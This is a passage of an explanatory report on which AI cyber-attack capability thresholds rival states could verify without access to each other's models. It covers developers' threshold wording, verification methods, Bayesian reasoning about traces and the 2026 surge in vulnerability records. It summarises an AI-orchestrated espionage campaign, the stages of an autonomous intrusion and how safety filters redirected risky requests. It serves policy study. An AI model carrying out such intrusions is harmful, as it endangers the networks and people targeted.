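# Which AI cyber thresholds rival states could observe without access to each other's models

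## Three levels of AI cyber capability and what a rival state must confirm

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, can write software, and the same skill lets them look for flaws in software and attack it. Under some proposals for an international agreement on AI, states would stop training more powerful models once a model reached a specified level of cyberattack ability, called the threshold. Each state bound by the agreement, or treaty party, would have to judge whether a developer in a rival state had crossed the threshold, probably without seeing the rival's models. It would have to rely on external traces, the effects of a model's capability that people outside the developer can see.

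Negotiators could choose a simpler trigger, such as the amount of computing power used in training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of large AI developers, sets out the trade-off. Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, but models trained with more of it are not always more dangerous. A capability threshold corresponds more closely to the danger, but is hard even for the model's own developer to measure.

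### Vulnerabilities, exploits and public records

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the working code or procedure that uses it. In the case of Log4Shell, for example, the vulnerability was that Log4j, a widely used logging library, treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to fetch and run code from another computer. The exploit was a short string typed into a field such as a login box, plus a server hosting the malicious code.

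The Log4Shell flaw had been in the library since 2013. It was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker and therefore unfixed, until Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, reported it in November 2021. In December it appeared as CVE-2021-44228 in the public international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, whose entries are called CVE records. Because the public record names Chen, Log4Shell is also a credited discovery. That record can't show whether someone else found the flaw in the previous eight years and kept it secret.

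Finding a flaw and building an exploit are separate skills, and AI models acquire them at different rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which models were given about 830 entry points into open-source programs and had to find and exploit a flaw. Mythos 5.1 and two earlier models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, each caused at least a crash in roughly 79 to 80% of trials. But Mythos 5.1 took over the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. A threshold based only on finding flaws would therefore have rated the three models as equal.

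### The three levels

Novice uplift is how much more able an unskilled person is to carry out a cyberattack with an AI model than with the tools they already had. Someone who has never programmed might get a model to write ransomware, explain why it failed on the first machine and fix it.

Expert-level discovery means that a model finds serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in well-tested software, as skilled human researchers do. For example, a model might read the source code of a current web browser and find a memory error, undetected after years of testing, that lets a web page run code on a visitor's computer.

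In an autonomous end-to-end attack, an AI system carries an intrusion from first access to final goal without a human directing the steps. For example, an operator names a company and asks for its customer database, and the system gets in, collects passwords, moves from machine to machine and copies the data out. A partial precedent is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers had an AI agent orchestrate the stages. Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score, although it used no more techniques than medium-risk attackers do. The orchestration set it apart, and a defender who only counted techniques would have missed it.

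The Frontier Model Forum finds only two core thresholds across its members: help for non-experts and autonomous attack. It treats zero-day discovery as an escalation point that nearly every company names. In an agreement between rivals, discovery should be a separate level because it leaves different evidence. A flaw that a model finds can appear in a public catalogue without an attack.

### How developers word them

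Negotiators would probably start from these texts, though no developer wrote its thresholds for a treaty. In the table, OpenAI's "Critical" wording follows its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and Google DeepMind's wording follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The two tiers come from Anthropic's system card, and the remaining rows come from the Forum's report.

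| Developer and threshold | What the model must be able to do | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Discovery or autonomous attack |
| OpenAI, Critical | Build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human help, or plan and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Discovery or autonomous attack |
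| Anthropic, Tier 1 | Give meaningful technical help with known techniques, while large operations still need human input | Uplift, not only for novices |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | Run operations completely on its own, develop novel offensive capability and adapt in order to persist | Autonomous attack |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Uplift, not only for novices |
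| Amazon | Enable a moderately skilled person to find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Uplift and discovery together |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Compromise a well-protected corporate network from end to end | Autonomous attack |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | Discovery |

Several of these texts combine levels that an outside observer would want to separate. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold through either discovery or autonomous attack, so a rival that watched only for intrusions could miss a model that reached it through discovery. Amazon's threshold concerns what a person can do with the model, so the evidence for it would be a person succeeding with its help.

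The baselines differ too. Amazon measures uplift against other publicly available research and tools, while Google measures it against a world without generative AI. If a capable model became free to download, the next model would add less uplift by Amazon's baseline but just as much by Google's. Two treaty parties using different baselines could therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree on whether it had crossed a threshold. They could also disagree on what counts as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, terms that the Frontier Model Forum concedes leave developers to their own judgment. The Forum also concedes that there is limited consensus on what counts as best practice in the defences a model must overcome.

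According to the Forum, the frameworks also concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out skilled, well-resourced groups, the kind that intelligence services run. This gap matters more in a treaty between states than it does between companies, because a rival's own cyber forces are the most likely users of an unreleased model.

Crossing one of these thresholds does not normally stop training either. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High rating delays deployment until the company has dealt with the risk, and a Critical rating also requires safeguards during development. The first version, from December 2023, came closer to requiring a halt, since it allowed further development only if a model scored "high" or below once safeguards were in place. Google requires its deployment safeguards for misuse only before external release, not for internal use or further development.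 Anthropic's two cyber tiers determine what safeguards a model needs before broad release. They appear in a separate compliance framework, not in the table of capability thresholds in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that tests AI models, shows what a more exact threshold might look like. A model reaches the template's cyber tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. This definition replaces most adjectives with numbers, but it depends on a test that only someone with access to the model can run.

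### Four claims behind one accusation

Suppose engineers at an electricity company find that an intruder used an uncatalogued flaw to break in and copy plans of the grid. Their government suspects a rival's AI. To invoke the agreement, the government would have to establish four things, and evidence for one would do little to establish the others.

A rival state must confirm that the event happened. It can confirm an intrusion through ordinary forensic work on its own networks, and a CVE record may be enough to confirm the discovery of a vulnerability. Novice uplift is harder to confirm because there may be no single event to point to. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether uplift means one attacker carrying out a large attack or many novices together shifting the balance against defenders.

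A rival state must show that an AI did the decisive work. Anthropic distinguishes its two tiers largely by whether an operation still depends on human input. The victim cannot see that input because it happens on the attacker's side. A fast, sustained intrusion might come from an AI agent working alone or from a skilled team with good scripts.

The government must also tie the model to a developer in the rival state, because attackers can rent a foreign model, download a published one, or steal one. The 2025 espionage campaign ran on Anthropic's model, so identifying the attackers would not by itself have revealed who built the AI. Attribution, the work of establishing who was behind an intrusion, therefore also has to determine whether an AI ran the operation and who built it.

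Finally, the rival state must confirm that the capability meets the agreed level. A single break-in is only one success, and it could be the model's best result in a thousand tries. OpenAI's wording for its Critical level refers to many hardened systems and all severity levels, and METR's wording refers to a success rate. The rival can't calculate a success rate without counting failed attempts, which often leave nothing that a victim would notice or report.

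A government that was 90% sure of each of the four claims, assuming the earlier ones were true, would be only about 66% sure of the whole accusation, because the probabilities multiply.

### Crossed, not crossed, and not ruled out

An agreement to halt needs parties to be confident that a rival that has crossed the threshold will be found out, and that a rival that appears to be complying is doing so. A single well-documented case could show that a rival has crossed, but no single observation can rule it out, because the capability may exist in a model that its developer uses internally but has not released.

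The more likely a rival is to leave a visible trace when it crosses a capability threshold, the more reassured a state can be when it sees none. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival has crossed, and assume there are no false alarms. If a crossing would produce a visible trace within a year with 90% probability, a year without one lowers the government's estimate to about 9%. If that probability is only 20%, the estimate falls only to about 44%. These numbers are invented, but the relation holds for any threshold, so a state needs to estimate the chance of a trace for each of the three levels.

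Companies have already faced the problem of confirming that a rival lacks a capability. Anthropic's scaling policy commits it to delay developing a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The policy uses "highly capable" to mean able to automate AI research, not carry out cyberattacks, but it requires the same kind of evidence. Anthropic adds that it will often lack enough information to tell whether the condition applies.

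Even a developer with full access to its model cannot always tell whether the model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that internal tests of its upcoming model Astra had left it unable to rule out Critical cyber capability. It tightened security and paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. An agreement that classified models only as "crossed" or "not crossed" would have had no category for that finding, and its drafters would need to decide whether to treat an uncertain result as a crossing.

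### Before the harm or after it

A halt is meant to prevent harm, so it matters when the evidence arrives. A CVE record that credits an AI with finding a serious flaw can appear before anyone has exploited the flaw. An intrusion report or a rise in cybercrime comes after people have been hurt, and by then the developer may be well into training a successor. Such late evidence can still justify sanctions or lead a party to end its own restraint, but it cannot prevent the harm that the threshold was meant to avert.

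OpenAI's notice about Astra is an example of an early trace, because the company published it within a day of reaching its conclusion, while the model was still unreleased. But the notice was voluntary, and a rival state could not have checked it. If such a notice obliged a whole country to stop training, developers would have a strong reason not to publish them.

### What "without access" rules out

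A treaty party without access does not have the rival model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), cannot see the developer's internal test results, and cannot send inspectors into laboratories or data centres. It can read public records, including the CVE catalogue and whatever developers publish, examine attacks on its own networks, and buy the models that its rival's companies sell. It can also use its national technical means, which are a state's own ways of monitoring others without their cooperation, such as satellites and signals intelligence.

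Developers' publications omit some of what a rival would most want to know. Anthropic's scaling policy commits it to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. This commitment covers only risks from misaligned systems or automated research, so a large increase in cyber capability alone would not trigger it.

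Buying access to a model has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. When filters on the previous public version, Fable 5.1, flagged a request as risky, most interfaces sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters did allow searches for flaws in source code, so a buyer could have tested some of the model's skill at finding them. On the cyber tests as a whole, however, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as Opus 4.8 did, so a rival state that bought a subscription and ran those tests would have measured the older model's capability.

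## What verification theory says about capabilities that cannot be counted

In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed in Washington to limit the tonnage of their warships. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that the treaty needed no inspections, because nobody thought a state could hide a naval build-up. Later nuclear agreements relied on satellites and in some cases on inspectors, but these also looked for objects or explosions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts can check such physical measurements against objective standards, but no comparable method exists for AI.

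A model's skill at breaking into computers has no physical properties to measure. Researchers who study verification, or how states check each other's compliance, have therefore concentrated on the chips, buildings and electricity that the model depends on. A treaty party that must confirm whether a model has crossed a capability threshold needs to know how much it can infer from that physical evidence.

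### Five methods that need no access

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations and sorts them by what the suspected state has to allow. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which require the state's permission. Two require manufacturers to build location tracking or automatic reporting into their chips. The other five, which the paper classes as national technical means, need little or no access.

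| Method | What a state observes | How the suspected state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Energy monitoring | Electricity use typical of large groups of chips | Mask the consumption or build inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Unusual imports of advanced chips and components | Make chips at home or use older ones |
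| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever insiders know and report | Impose secrecy and keep the organisation small |

The ten methods are meant to detect unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. With energy monitoring, for example, a state measures the electricity entering a site to estimate how many operations the chips perform, and from that whether the site is larger than the agreement allows. But the same electricity could be used to train a model that finds zero-days, train one that makes videos, or answer customers' questions. Wasil and colleagues concede that national technical means are limited when a violation lies in software. They leave for future work how states could check that others carry out required tests of their models.

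Whistleblowers are the exception in the table, because an engineer who has read the test results could tell a foreign government what the model did. The government would have only that engineer's word, though, and the engineer's employer and state both have reasons to watch staff closely. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews to get around such obstruction, but a foreign interviewer would need the suspected state's consent.

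Outsiders cannot always detect even large computing sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how small a site can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. They measure sites in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Satellites reliably detect sites of about 10,000 units, which draw some 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of their size. A site of 1,000 units can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 units fit into a 12-metre container.

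The figure of 10,000 comes from a single open study, and intelligence services may do better. It also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 units. A newer paper, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal a data centre on the seabed. Finding a hidden data centre would still not reveal what the models running there could do.

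### What more ambitious schemes add

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closer to addressing capability. They ask how states could locate AI chips, rule out large training runs on chips whose location they know, and trust the results of tests on each other's models. To locate chips, they propose tracking them from the factory, because they expect secret data centres to be hard to find and developers to learn to spread one training run over many sites. Only the last task concerns what a model can do, and it depends on certified evaluations, which the developer's state must allow.

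An appendix to their report covers what ordinary intelligence gathering could add. Outsiders can estimate the capability of a widely used system fairly easily, by trying it or watching its effect on the economy. For a secret model that only its developer uses, they would need hacking, spies, leaks or interviews, which Scher and Thiergart rate as more difficult.

They expect powerful systems to spread widely because of the money to be made. There is less reason to expect this of offensive cyber capability, since a state may gain more from a zero-day if nobody knows it has one. Elsewhere in the report, they say that in a contest between states the best models would probably stay internal and publicly available ones would lag behind.

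*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that one can fail without the whole system failing. The three hardware layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record such things as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The paper's summary marks only national intelligence as possibly feasible for one state acting alone, and calls its effectiveness unclear. The paper lists satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to the six layers.

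Even with better sensors, the six layers also cannot correct a poorly chosen rule. States might verify perfectly that a model scored below an agreed mark on a risk test, yet have chosen a test or a mark that fails to separate dangerous models from safe ones. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rule as a separate problem and focus on checking compliance with whatever rule states adopt. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments track AI progress in other countries, but adds that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, which makes it hard to turn scores into a level of risk and harder still to set red lines.

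*Verification for International AI Governance* is the most explicit of these reports about the limits of unilateral verification. Harack and colleagues conclude that it cannot, alone, reliably establish whether a state is obeying rules on AI. Spies and hackers may learn important things about a rival's data centres, but a state cannot rely on them for continuous knowledge of every computation there.

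They propose a cooperative remedy in which equipment in each data centre would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix a record of the work without revealing it. The parties would jointly build a neutral data centre, where agreed programs could later check the real data against those strings and test whether the work had followed the rules, without either side reading the other's secrets. By the report's estimate, states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort.

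The same report is more pessimistic about cyberweapons. It describes robust agreements on their creation as infeasible because states can develop and stockpile them in secret. The United States and China avoided this problem in 2015 by making promises about conduct, specifically commercial spying, without limiting each other's capabilities.

A frontier model is easier to notice than a conventional cyberweapon in one respect, because training it takes thousands of chips, whereas a small team can write an exploit on ordinary computers. The model becomes harder to notice once it is trained, because running it can take far less hardware than training it did.

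Methods that don't rely on hardware mostly require cooperation too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways to monitor models and projects directly: compulsory reports, outside evaluations, inspections, resident auditors, automated auditors, espionage and whistleblowers. A rival without access can use espionage, and can offer whistleblowers money or asylum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms, some of them for finding covert projects, but under the restrictions it considers, a covert project is a violation whatever its model can do. Under a capability threshold, a rival that found the project would still have to determine what the model can do.

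### Why one draft treaty limits computing power instead

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but they limit computing power instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

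The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and requires approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. Any group of chips faster than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility. The authors cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit prevents disputes over wording, such as what counts as "meaningful" uplift.

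The objection about prediction applies less directly to a halt that begins once some model has crossed a cyber threshold, because the parties could test the finished model instead of forecasting its capabilities. But they would also have accepted that at least one such model exists. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because they argue that once a dangerous model exists, states have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which takes more invasive measures.

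The MIRI draft does address capability, but only through checks that require access to the lab or the model. For runs above 10²² FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the training code on site, and the treaty's technical body could demand copies of the model and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities.

Computing power also becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time. According to one estimate cited in the paper, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that rate continued, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of the agreement would take about 1.2 × 10²² four years later, barely above the level at which monitoring begins. To keep its limits on computing power meaningful, the draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods, though these restrictions are harder to check.

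How well outsiders could enforce the limit depends on how high it is. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, the 100 that fit in a container would take about four months, and 10,000, roughly the smallest site that satellites reliably find, would take little more than a day. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four cap training compute, and the highest caps are 10²⁷ FLOP. A site with 10,000 chips would take more than three years to reach that, so a cheating state would want a larger site, which would be easier to see. The higher cap is therefore easier to enforce by satellite, but it permits models trained with a thousand times as much computation.

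### The sceptics and the replies to them

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers could deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close. This arrangement, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, requires each side to know roughly how far the other has got. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives four reasons to doubt that they would know this.

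Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, since better algorithms can achieve the same result with less hardware. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American policymakers said they were surprised, although the US government had followed Chinese AI for years. Progress may also come in bursts too short for intelligence agencies to detect, and in many laboratories at once. Spying on a rival's progress also looks much like stealing its secrets, so it could provoke a crisis.

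Mistakes in either direction would do serious harm. A government might read a stockpile of chips for a national cloud service as a rush to build superintelligence and attack it, or might miss a new model design. According to the commentary, Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that states need ways to tell destabilising projects from acceptable ones, and expect AI-assisted verification to help once development needs less concentrated computing. The commentary's objection is that those tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. A false alarm under a cyber threshold would probably do less damage than one that set off sabotage, but it could still end a halt that both sides were observing.

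In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in the United States by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object to the whole approach of counting and capping weapons. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They note that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage. They want the United States to deny China chips and chip-making tools instead of negotiating limits.

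Dodge and Hochberg's point about purpose is sound, and it applies fully to cyber capability because defenders and attackers use the same skill to find flaws. They also argue that computing power is not suited to inspections or ceilings. That is hard to reconcile with their own policy of export controls, which also depend on knowing where chips go, and they complain that the present controls leak.

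Harack and colleagues answer the claim that nothing can be counted by pointing out that a state's stock of chips is finite. The more chips verifiers can account for, the fewer can be used for something forbidden. If a country has a million AI chips and verifiers know what 950,000 of them did last year, any hidden work that year used at most 50,000 chips' worth of computing. Secretly produced chips would make that limit too low, though producing them would compete with declared production for money and engineers. This accounting limits the possible scale of hidden work without requiring verifiers to recognise its purpose. However, it needs the country's cooperation, and even a perfect account of chip-hours would not show how good the resulting model was at breaking into networks.

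Even when states cooperate on verification, they have to make a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with the inspection numbers proposed in the 1963 test-ban talks. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

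Daley argues that in AI the familiar problems of verification make one another worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors see. The restriction leaves doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which revives the fear of espionage. Better analytical tools do not solve this, because a tool that detects a forbidden training run can also extract more secrets from the data that inspectors collect.

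His example is an agreement on computing power, and a cyber threshold would make the problem worse. The most convincing proof that a model can find and exploit zero-days is a set of working exploits. A state that showed them to its rival would hand over part of its arsenal or see the flaws patched. If a state had none to show, it could satisfy a suspicious rival only by letting that rival test the model, which is what the state most wants to protect.

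Daley still sees ways to improve verification. He wants monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what inspectors kept. He would have trusted panels test claims about evasion, so that opponents cannot treat every imaginable trick as fatal. He also wants rivals to try out methods together before they negotiate, as seismologists did for two decades before the comprehensive test-ban treaty. He thinks these measures would slow the circle but not stop it. He describes computing power as "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself", partly because a model can gain new abilities by using more computation on each answer, with no new training run to detect.

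The sceptics and the designers of verification schemes disagree about what rival states could achieve together, but their views are much closer on what one state can learn alone. Neither group offers a way to infer a model's abilities from its hardware.

### How much a trace should change a government's mind

A treaty party would have to look for traces that bear on capability more directly, such as a leaked test report or an unusual attack. The weight of such a trace depends on how often it would appear if the rival had crossed the threshold and how often it would appear anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two with the government's starting estimate:

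odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if crossed ÷ chance of the evidence if not crossed)

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has crossed the threshold, and then learns that the rival is building a very large data centre. Suppose also that rivals do this 60% of the time after crossing and 30% of the time otherwise, because ordinary AI services need data centres too. All these numbers are invented. In 1,000 such situations, 200 rivals would have crossed, and 120 of them would be building. Of the 800 that had not crossed, 240 would also be building. So 120 of the 360 builders would have crossed, and the probability rises only to 33%.

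Now suppose the government obtains what looks like a leaked test report in which the rival's model breaks into hardened networks unaided. Such a report might surface 30% of the time after a crossing and 1% of the time otherwise, through forgery or misreading. In the same 1,000 situations, it would surface 60 times when the rival had crossed and 8 times when the rival had not. Seeing the report therefore raises the probability of a crossing to 88%, although most crossings would not produce one.

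If no report surfaces, that leaves 140 rivals that have crossed the threshold and 792 that have not, so the probability of a crossing falls only to 15%. The table adds a third, more informative kind of trace for comparison.

| Invented trace | Appears if crossed | Appears if not crossed | Probability if seen | Probability if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and ambiguous | 60% | 30% | 33% | 12.5% |
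| Distinctive but usually missing | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |
| Distinctive and almost unavoidable | 95% | 1% | 96% | about 1% |

A trace confirms that a threshold has been crossed if it seldom appears without a crossing. Its absence is reassuring only if a crossing would almost certainly have produced it, which is a separate property. A leaked report can therefore settle the matter when it appears, but its absence is only weak evidence that no crossing occurred. The absence of the ambiguous trace is slightly more reassuring than the absence of the distinctive one, because the ambiguous trace would have turned up more often after a crossing.

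The 88% figure is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If false reports surfaced 5% of the time instead of 1%, the same leak would raise the probability only to 60%. For cyber capability, this rate depends on how often skilled people, or AI models still below the threshold, leave the same trace. Even with a 1% rate, a government whose starting estimate was 5% would reach 61% after seeing the report, while one that started at 50% would reach 97%, so two allies could study the same document in good faith and disagree about ending the agreement.

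Watching for several traces helps less than it seems to. If three distinctive traces were independent and all stayed absent, the probability that the capability exists would fall from 20% to about 8%. But they are unlikely to be independent, because a developer that keeps its model internal and its staff quiet suppresses all three. A government would then learn little more from the absence of all three than from the absence of one.

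Harack and colleagues observe that a state can easily prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, just as a nuclear test proves that a state has the bomb. A state has no equivalent way to prove that it lacks a capability, so even an honest rival can do little to help with verification.

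## Public vulnerability records as a sign of expert-level discovery

Expert-level discovery can produce public CVE records before anyone is hurt. The number of new records roughly doubled in 2026, and several of the groups that count them think AI is a major reason. A treaty party would need to know whether this growth shows that a particular country's model has reached the threshold.

### How a finding becomes a CVE record

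Whoever finds a flaw, with or without AI, usually reports it privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the software. The maintainers check that the flaw is real and that an attacker could use it. A CVE Numbering Authority then assigns an identifier and publishes the record. Many large software makers are numbering authorities for their own products. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA is its only sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

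Human reviewers decide which findings become public records. At a CVE Program forum on AI-enabled discovery on 30 July, Ben Edwards of the security company Empirical Security stressed that findings still need validation and coordination first (CVE Program, 2026). Some participants said they now receive at least ten times as many reports as before, and many complained of duplicates and false positives. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, and that his team accepted one of them as a valid CVE.

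A public vulnerability record is better evidence than a developer's own tally because someone outside the developer has usually examined the flaw. But this review also makes the number of records depend partly on how many reviewers are available. A model that found ten times as many flaws would not produce ten times as many records if the same volunteers had to check them.

The numbering authority also fills in the credit field. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, points out that credits have no standard format and that each authority handles them differently.

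### The rise in 2026

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) examined all vulnerability disclosures from January to August. The monthly number rose from 5,045 to 10,740 over that period, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the study. This count includes many disclosures that have little to do with expert-level discovery. Many came from a handful of vendors, including Totolink, which makes router firmware.

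Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that follows AI progress, used a narrower count that fits the definition better. It included only records of high or critical severity from 21 well-known sources, such as Microsoft, Apple and the Linux project. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the monthly count peaked at about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July, roughly five times the earlier peak.

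FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, forecasts the number of CVE records published each year. Its median forecast in February was 59,427. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that by the end of April the catalogue had 6,420 more records than FIRST's model had predicted for that date, an excess of 46.3%. The revised forecast of about 66,000 is almost exactly the February figure plus that excess, which suggests that FIRST expects publication to return to the originally predicted pace for the rest of the year.

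In September CISA cited a projection of 96,000 CVE records for the year, and the catalogue had passed that figure by mid-November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 records by 13 November and that the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 by the next morning.

| Count | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| All disclosures in one month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) |
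| High and critical records from 21 organisations in one month | about 490 (highest before Mythos Preview) | about 2,500 (July 2026) |
| All records in one year, by CVE.ICU's count | 48,150 (2025) | 97,664 (2026, to 14 November) |

The failed forecasts matter because a state can call a rise suspicious only if it knows what to expect. Professional forecasters of this number, with all the public data, were too low by a third with seven weeks of the year left. A treaty party that treated any large excess over the forecast as a warning would have been warned in the spring, but would not have known which developer to suspect.

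### Other explanations for the rise

Epoch AI concedes that part of the increase may reflect greater interest in finding bugs. Data from GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, give a rough measure of this. GitHub received four times as many vulnerability reports in the first three months of 2026 as in the previous 90 days, from more than twice as many people, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). The average person therefore filed somewhat less than twice as many reports as before, so the larger number of people reporting accounts for at least as much of the growth as higher output per person.

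AI may also have attracted the newcomers, since people who could not search code for flaws can now ask a model to do it. But if many moderately skilled people are finding more bugs with AI, that would be closer to novice uplift than to expert-level discovery. The GitHub surge also began before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume, as Madison Oliver Ficorilli of GitHub told Garrity.

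Changes in reporting also raised the total. The CVE Program has allowed more organisations to issue identifiers, so some of the new entries are flaws that previously had no easy route into the catalogue, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that FIRST's forecasters also point to numbering authorities clearing their backlogs and to growth in GitHub's security advisories. These changes should affect Epoch AI's figures less, because Epoch AI follows the same 21 established organisations throughout.

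Severity scores can change after publication. When Epoch AI updated its data, the record before Mythos Preview rose from about 440 to about 490. That 11% revision is too small to explain a fivefold increase. A change in how people score new flaws is harder to rule out, because speakers at the CVE Program's forum warned that AI-assisted reports can overstate severity, particularly when a model assigns a score without working through the scoring criteria.

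Release schedules also distort individual months. Oracle, one of the 21 organisations in Epoch AI's data, fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, a record for the company, according to Carrier Management (2026). If many of those fixes produced new high-severity records, this one update would account for a large part of the jump between June and July.

Together these factors might explain a large share of the global increase, but they probably don't explain most of the increase Epoch AI found. The Firefox team says it has used frontier models to find and fix flaws since February, and Microsoft has announced its own AI tool for finding them. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI-assisted search. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that AI models somewhere can find serious flaws in well-tested software.

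Public vulnerability records provide weaker evidence for thresholds with stricter wording. A CVE record shows that a flaw exists, whereas OpenAI's Critical level requires working exploits or complete attacks. Cisco's threat intelligence unit, Talos, says the models are finding known types of flaws in decades of old code and have not discovered a new class of flaw (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

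Talos expects the surge to peak for that reason. It cites the precedent of format string flaws, which arise when a program treats a user's text as formatting instructions. This class of flaw emerged in 2000, and discoveries rose until 2005, then declined. If AI-found flaws follow the same curve, the count will fall once the models have worked through the old code and companies use AI to check new code before release. A more capable model could then produce fewer records than Mythos Preview did, so a treaty party could not take a falling count as a sign of restraint.

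### A global total names no country

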